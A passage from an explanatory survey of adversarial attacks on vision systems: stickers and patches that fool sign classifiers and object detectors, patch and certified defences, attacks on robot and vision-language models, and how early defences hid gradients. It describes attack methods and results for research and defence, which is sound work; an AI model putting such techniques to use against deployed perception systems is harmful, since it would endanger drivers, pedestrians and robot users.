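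The researchers attacked a small classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of American road sign. With black and white stickers on the stop sign, the classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. The margin was sometimes narrow: at 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier assigned 37% to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop". The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone from a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and sampled every tenth frame. The classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames.

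However, someone had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before it was classified. When the researchers instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the attack's success rate averaged 70%.

### Object detectors and how to score them

A car's software receives a whole street scene and has to find the sign before it can read it. An object detector does this by drawing boxes around objects and labelling each one. YOLO v2, a fast detector that researchers have often attacked, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object and the probability of each of 80 classes. It discards boxes whose combined score is below a threshold, then removes duplicates that overlap heavily.

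When evaluators score a detector, they usually count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover together. A predicted box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by about a third of its width and still count as correct.

They then rank the detections by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a picture contains two people and the detector's three boxes are, in order of confidence, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector has found the first person and 2/3 when it has found the second, so average precision is about 0.83. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

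An attack on a detector can have three results. The detector misses an object if the attacker pushes the object's score below the threshold in every box. It mislabels the object if a box stays above the threshold but another class scores higher. It reports a false object if the attacker raises a score above the threshold where there is none.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos of the altered stop signs. Both found the signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle, and that detectors are harder to attack because their boxes never sit exactly on the object. They saw no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector.

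Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues provided such evidence within months, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They changed the attack to minimise the highest "stop sign" score in any of YOLO v2's boxes, and averaged over random positions, sizes and perspectives. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, at distances of up to 30 feet.

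| Attack and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the sign, YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Same poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 |

The last row shows a transfer attack, which lost the most effectiveness outdoors. The researchers also made stickers that YOLO v2 detected as stop signs, though they call those results preliminary.

The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes a printed patch by Thys and colleagues that stops the YOLO object detector from spotting whoever carries it.

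Brown and colleagues had expected a patch to make an object detector report one false object without affecting how it detected the rest of the scene. Liu and colleagues then built a patch that makes the detector YOLO miss everything in the image, wherever the patch is placed. It cut YOLO's mean average precision (mAP) from 0.657 to 0.0002.

### Defending detectors against patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV, introduced the first common benchmark for patch defences. The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted these into photographs of people and everyday scenes to produce 94,000 images. APRICOT, an earlier collection of photographed patches, has 1,011 images. They compared 11 defences, most of which look for the patch and erase it before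 the detector processes the image. The table gives the average precision for detecting people with six of these defences.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.31 | – |
| NutNet | Generative model of ordinary images | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| PAD | Large segmentation model | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 0.72 | 0.30 |
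| SAC | Segmentation network trained on patches | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations | 0.57 | 0.06 |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car, while NutNet is among the fastest defences. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better, so accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of a defence's value.

Zheng and colleagues also report that patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog, get past most defences. Their results suggest that the defences gained little because these patches had done little damage. Without any defence, average precision was 0.73 and 0.71 under the two natural-looking attacks, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 under three others. With NutNet, average precision was 0.81 under both natural-looking attacks and 0.68 under one of the ordinary ones.

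The physical tests used 30 printed patches, photographed with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from 0.60 at 3 metres to 0.85 at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight on, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than several other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. The test used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle for each patch.

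Many of the defences lost much of their benefit under adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, and an attacker could get past LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model, because attackers struggle to optimise through it. A better attack could remove this protection.

### Robots and models that act on what they see

A robot's control model turns camera images into movements, so a patch in view could make the robot fail at its task. In October 2026, Wu, Huang and colleagues attacked three such models in *PASA-KV*, with full access to the weights. Against FastWAM, they computed a single patch for ten tasks that covered about 5% of the main camera's view. They optimised the patch to disturb the visual information that the action-choosing part of the model uses most.

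In simulation, FastWAM's success rate over 500 attempts fell from 92.4% to 0%. Patches computed in the same way for two other models had much less effect, reducing LingBot-VA's success rate from 92.4% to 87.2% and Cosmos Policy's from 96.8% to 89.2%. The effect on FastWAM depended heavily on which layers the patch targeted. FastWAM succeeded in 1.5% of attempts when the patch targeted the layers that most affected what the action part read, and in 47.5% when a comparable patch targeted the layers whose contents a patch could change most.

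They also tested a real robot arm on tasks such as putting a pen in a cup. With the patch, the arm failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks that it could at least sometimes do without it. The researchers used software to insert the patch into the head camera's image before the model received it, rather than printing it, and had not optimised it over angles or lighting. The experiment therefore shows that a corrupted image can make a physical robot fail, but not whether a sticker on the table could do the same.

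Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, tested 13 vision-language models on 832 questions about scenes from driving, robot manipulation and similar settings. The tests used only image files, and the attackers had no access to the models. The models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly on unaltered images. Perturbations confined to parts of the scene, as a sticker would be, left the error rate at 33.0%. The best attack that could alter the whole image raised it to 54.6%, and adding false instructions to the question raised it to 64.8%.

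### How real the threat is

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks, meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, against 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because on academic models the copies did about as well as the originals or better. Against certain functions of certain cars, however, an attack worked every time.

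One likely reason for the failures is that these cars remember. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until the car has passed. To hide a sign, the stickers must therefore work every time the system looks, while an invented sign has to succeed only once. If each look were independent and the attack succeeded with probability $p$, its chances over $n$ looks would be

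$$p^n \ \text{for hiding a sign}, \qquad 1-(1-p)^n \ \text{for inventing one}.$$

Stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Over ten independent looks, the chance of hiding it every time would be 20% indoors and 1% outdoors. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real chances are probably higher, but still far below the rates per frame. An attack that makes the system detect a nonexistent sign in only 10% of looks would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent looks. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for a system's memory of signs it has detected, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. They tested only hiding attacks on commercial cars, so attacks that create false detections remain less tested, although they are more promising against such systems.

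Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that, when placed on the camera, causes errors without any change to the objects in view, but the attacker needs access to the victim's camera.

A more general objection is that criminals have easier options. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue from industry case studies that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tricks. Makers of phishing pages, for example, get past image-based detectors by blurring or cropping a company's logo. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. A computed sticker is worth the trouble only if the attacker needs human drivers to keep reading the sign correctly or wants the cause to stay hidden. Armies have stronger motives and larger budgets than criminals,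 and DARPA has since funded red-teaming of battlefield AI.

There seems to be no public record of a criminal using a computed patch or sticker against a deployed camera system. But a successful attack could easily be mistaken for an ordinary recognition error, so the lack of recorded cases is only limited evidence that these systems are safe.

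## Training for robustness and proving it

The defence with the best record against altered images is adversarial training, in which engineers attack a network throughout its training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. This makes the network much harder to fool but doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks on any particular image. Certified defences do give that guarantee, but usually for smaller perturbations and with a greater loss of accuracy.

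### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over images $x$ with labels $y$. The maximum represents an attacker finding the worst allowed perturbation of each image, and the minimum represents an engineer choosing weights that keep the loss low even on those perturbed images. Ordinary training leaves out the maximum and lowers the average loss on unaltered images.

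Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between an inner loop (step 2 below) and an outer one:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image, against the network as it now stands.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.
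4. Discard the perturbed images and go on to the next batch.

The perturbations have to be generated anew each time, because a fixed set would only train the network to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself.

Step 3 does not account for the fact that new weights also change which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, this doesn't matter for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In practice, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

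Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack and also on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method at large budgets, it learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size could learn the task from unaltered images. The researchers explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate whole boxes of allowed perturbations around the points, not just the points themselves.

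### Cost, accuracy and the choice of norm

An ordinary training step runs each image forward through the network once and computes gradients backward once. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass. A training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The multiple is below eleven presumably because the attack steps need no gradient for the weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole.

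Accuracy on unaltered images falls as well. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust networks listed by RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, because it falls to 14.0 when only exact matches of design are included, while the other two hardly change.

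Some loss is to be expected if robust networks give up faint patterns that help to predict the label, as the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues implies. Engineers can partly choose how much to give up. A popular variant called TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019, minimises

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards right answers on unaltered images, the second rewards answers that stay put under attack, and β sets the balance. But a larger β does not always buy more robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), raised it from 2 to 6 for one CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also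 slipped, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of these networks at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Anyone whose system acts only on confident answers would have to reset the threshold.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. During training at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, a network never receives an image in which one black pixel has turned white. In 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits was highly vulnerable to L2 perturbations and to changes in just a few pixels. The network had seemed to resist L2 perturbations when Mądry's group attacked it with PGD, but Schott's group tried other attacks. Even in the norm used for training, its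 accuracy dropped sharply soon after the perturbation budget exceeded the training budget.

Larger networks trained against perturbations in one norm seem to gain more protection against perturbations in other norms. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network only against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, yet it kept 70.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. It kept 46.7% at a budget of 75 under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Both figures were at least 12 points above the previous best for networks trained this way. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable, so the figures do not show that the network is equally robust to both kinds of attack.

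### What raised the scores

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' work. The table lists some entries from RobustBench's ranking, all tested against perturbations of up to 8/255. The "extra photographs" come from outside CIFAR-10, and a generative model produced the synthetic images.

| Year | Training images | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
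| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

(A WideResNet is a convolutional network. The first number in its name is its depth in layers and the second its width relative to a basic design.)

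The ranking contains a few near-controlled comparisons. In 2020 one team trained WideResNet-70-16 and got 65.9% with extra photographs and 57.1% without them. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.8% with extra photographs. In this case, the extra photographs added almost nine points and the larger network added about three.

Adversarial training needs so many images because it overfits badly. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while accuracy on the attacked training images keeps improving. The network is memorising its 50,000 training images and the perturbations allowed around each one.

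It is less obvious why synthetic images help. They come from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps, and that model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. It adds no information about the world that was not already there. But it fills in plausible pictures between the real ones, and that seems to be what the network lacks. Wu and colleagues varied the mixture for a vision transformer, testing it with 40-step PGD:

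| Share of generated images in training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| All | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Classifiers could be trained almost as well without real photographs, as long as the image generator had been trained on them. The generated images also raised clean accuracy by 17 points, so clean and robust accuracy can improve together given enough data.

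### The scaling law of 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, tried to work out how far this could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. The simplest, for a perfect generator, is

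$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants found by fitting. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A worse generator raises $E$ and changes how much each additional image helps.

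One finding was that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about a point higher. Following the formula with more computation then produced a network that processed 500 million images in training and reached the 73.71% in the table.

The forecast was much gloomier, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ operations for the study's best network. These figures deserve little trust because they extrapolate over so many powers of ten from one family of networks. The slowness of the gains is better supported,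 since it shows within the range the study measured.

To investigate the remaining 10%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three team members tried to classify the attacked versions and got about 64% right, an accuracy 25% lower than on the originals. If people would correctly classify every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling.

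Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the raters picked the same wrong class as the network. So an attack on a robust network can turn some tiny photographs into pictures of something else with a perturbation of only 8/255. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

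That is a useful warning about the 8/255 budget, but the comparison with people is rough because all three raters belonged to the research team and the attack targeted the network rather than human vision. The network's higher score also calls for caution, since every image removed was one it had failed on. Attacking a different network would produce different perturbations, so the cleaned-up test set can't be used for other networks without new human ratings.

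### The best scores

The table gives the highest robust accuracies that appear to stand as of late 2026, each measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Images and budget | Source | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.00 | 86.06 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45 | 44.07 |
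| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 |

None of these four results is in RobustBench's ranking, which is rather out of date. Bunzel notes that the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. The lack of change at the top since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped.

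The table leaves out MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the internal activations of an already robust network. Under the standard attacks, MeanSparse networks score slightly higher than those in the table on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, and they lead RobustBench's ImageNet ranking with 62.12%. However, the scores of two MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 fall to 73.10% and 68.94% under stronger attacks. The same two networks score 73.71% and 71.07% without MeanSparse, so there is no good reason to think it helped.

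Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result came from a vision transformer that processed about as many images in training as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, 500 million. The change of design therefore added a little over a point. Results on ImageNet have improved much faster. Wang and colleagues increased the largest network from about 200 million weights to a billion and used more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To limit the computation, they trained the network first on 5.12 billion samples shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, under a weak attack, and then on far fewer at full size, under a stronger one. The result beat the previous record by 11.4 points.

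An attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify about 22% of the images it would otherwise get right. For the ImageNet network, the figure is about 15% when the attacker can change each pixel value by only half as much. Stronger attacks could raise both figures.

### A proof from noise and votes

A certified defence replaces "no attack succeeded" with "no attack of this size can succeed". The method that scales best to large photographs is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It works with any classifier, however complicated:

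1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each, drawn for every value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

If the winning class has probability $p$ of being chosen for a noisy copy, and $p$ is more than one half, the vote cannot change under any perturbation whose L2 length is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

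where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve, as in the sphere theorem of Gilmer and colleagues.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with $p$. Picture the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on the image, with a share $p$ of the cloud inside the region that the classifier calls "cat". An attacker who changes the image by δ slides the whole cloud by δ. The region that would lose the most votes is one with a flat edge at right angles to the slide. In that direction the cloud is an ordinary bell curve, and the edge lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from its centre. So "cat" keeps at least a share

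$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

of the votes, which falls to one half only when the slide reaches length $R$. Any other shape of region does at least as well.

If σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 would leave "cat" with at least about 91% of the votes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows perturbations of length up to about 1.74, which is outside the guarantee. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to about 5/255 to every value. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, $p$ would have to be at least 0.99975.

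Randomised smoothing is in practice a defence against L2 perturbations, and it can't usefully certify larger photographs against small changes to every value. Changing every value of a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph by 4/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length about 6.1, because the photograph has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 one. Noise heavy enough to certify against a perturbation of that length would obscure the picture.

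Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ because its exact value is unknown. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to work out a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound does not exceed one half, the classifier abstains. The certificate is therefore statistical, and it is slow to compute. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

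More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for a classifier trained on noisy images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, in per cent, show the exchange:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
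| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

Most of the later gains came from removing the noise before classifying. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier can be treated as a single classifier. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a ready-made diffusion model with a strong ordinary classifier and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 71%. In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues used the diffusion model itself as the classifier and certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5.

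Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps 86% accuracy under attack with perturbations of size 0.5. Proven accuracy is lower, probably partly because attackers have yet to find some harmful perturbations and partly because the proof has to allow for a worse classifier than the real one.

### Proofs for the L-infinity norm

The usual approach for changes to every value at once is to track ranges. If each value of the image can move by 8/255 either way, simple arithmetic gives the lowest and highest possible output of each unit in the first layer, then in the second, and so on. The classifier is certain to choose the true class under any of these changes if the lowest possible logit for that class is above the highest possible logit for every other class.

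The ranges widen from layer to layer because the arithmetic assumes that each unit can reach its extreme independently, even though the same perturbation affects them all. On an ordinary deep network, the final ranges are too wide to prove anything. Engineers therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

RobustBench lists one such network, from 2020, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its proven accuracy is 32.24%, very close to the 32.64% it keeps under the best attacks, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reached a proven accuracy of 40.06% with a network whose units measure distances instead of computing weighted sums, but its clean accuracy was also below 60%. The proven 40.06% is still far below the 75% that adversarially trained networks keep in tests, and a user who rarely expects an attack would give up a lot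 of clean accuracy for the guarantee.

### Cleaning the image first

Researchers have also used diffusion models as a defence, though without a certificate of robustness. Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. The defender adds a moderate amount of random noise to the incoming image, enough to mask a faint perturbation but not the main shapes. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The method is appealing because the classifier needs no adversarial training and the defender doesn't have to guess which norm an attacker will use.

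In its original tests, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of about 90%, which would have put it level with the best adversarially trained networks of the following year. But a white-box attacker has to compute gradients back through every denoising step, with fresh random noise each time, and those tests used approximations that weakened the attack. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with better gradients, averaged over many random runs, and its robust accuracy fell to about 51%.

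In 2024, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu objected to how such tests count success. Because the cleaning is random, the same altered image may fail on one try and succeed on another. Most tests allowed the attacker only one try, but an attacker who can resubmit the image needs only one success. When they corrected the gradients and allowed repeated tries, the defence collapsed. They also argue that the attack steers the diffusion model itself, so that the "cleaned" image has features of the wrong class.

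DiffPure and the certified method of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues both combine random noise, a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier. The latter takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and certifies robustness only within the radius that the vote supports. Because no attack can overturn a correct proof, those certified results have not needed revising.

### Many resolutions and many layers

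In August 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to achieve high robustness with little extra effort. They gave a network several versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with a little random noise and jitter. An attacker then has to find a perturbation that works at every resolution.

Their second idea was to use the predictions of the network's intermediate layers. They had noticed that a perturbation made to fool the final layer often left the earlier layers' predictions intact. They attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the results with a rule they called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gave it, and finally takes a middle value across the layers for each class. No single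 layer can then make a class win by giving it an enormous score.

They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using a network pretrained on ImageNet without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise as the target class. Many researchers take this as a sign of real robustness because it suggests that the network relies on the features people see.

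The results were overturned in November 2024, when Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr showed that the random noise and the voting rule had hidden the useful gradients from the standard attacks. With attacks adapted to the defence, they cut the robust accuracy of versions without adversarial training from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. A network can therefore yield recognisable perturbations and still be easy to fool. The 78% figure came from the same standard attacks, so it should not be ranked among the best scores.

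## How defences are tested, and why most early ones failed

The multi-resolution defence of 2024 looked robust until researchers designed attacks specifically for it. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack may miss a harmful perturbation that exists. *RobustBench* points out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as networks grow.

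One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. In their testing guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by using two networks of the same size:

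1. Train the first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to every class for each training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Put the second network into use with T set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that the richer labels would make the network's output vary more smoothly around each image. They reported that the success rate of a targeted attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They credited the drop to gradients that had shrunk by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

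Carlini and Wagner traced the shrinkage to the change of temperature in step 4. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and they are no longer divided when the network is in use. The absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. If the largest logit would have led the second largest by 5, it now leads by about 500, and the second class's probability drops to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and usually the gradient too. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the boundaries between classes can stay exactly where they were even when the attacker has no gradient to follow.

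Researchers call this gradient masking. The network still makes the errors, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits, so the rounding did not affect it. It found an adversarial example for every image under each of three norms, with perturbations at most slightly larger than those for an undistilled network. In the original test of temperature, the older attack's success on digits had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their L2 attack, temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A transfer attack also worked, once the attacker required the wrong class to lead by a large enough margin in the substitute network's logits.

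Dividing the logits by T made one of the older attacks work again but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Papernot and colleagues later extended their method to handle the numerical instability, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### The audit of 2018

By 2018 most designers tested their defences against multi-step attacks, and many defences seemed to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the attack limits the designers had set. Because the audit covered every paper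 of this kind at the conference, it is better evidence of the general standard of testing than a few hand-picked failures would be.

Some of the defences included a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is zero. The auditors ran the image forward through the real defence but computed the gradient as though a smooth function stood in place of the awkward step. Many defences merely clean the image with some function $g$ before an ordinary classifier $f$, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then ignore the cleaning on the way back:

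$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps.

Other defences made random choices, so a single gradient reflected only one set of choices. The auditors averaged the gradient over many sets, as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle had done with camera angles. One such defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the possible patterns as computationally impossible, but the auditors defeated the defence using only a sample of them.

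A third group of defences put the image through a long calculation that made gradients extremely small or extremely large. The smooth stand-in worked against one of these, PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical ones. Where the stand-in isn't enough, an attacker can search only among images that the calculation leaves unchanged.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the audit (%) |
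|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or after dropping pixels | ImageNet | Over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

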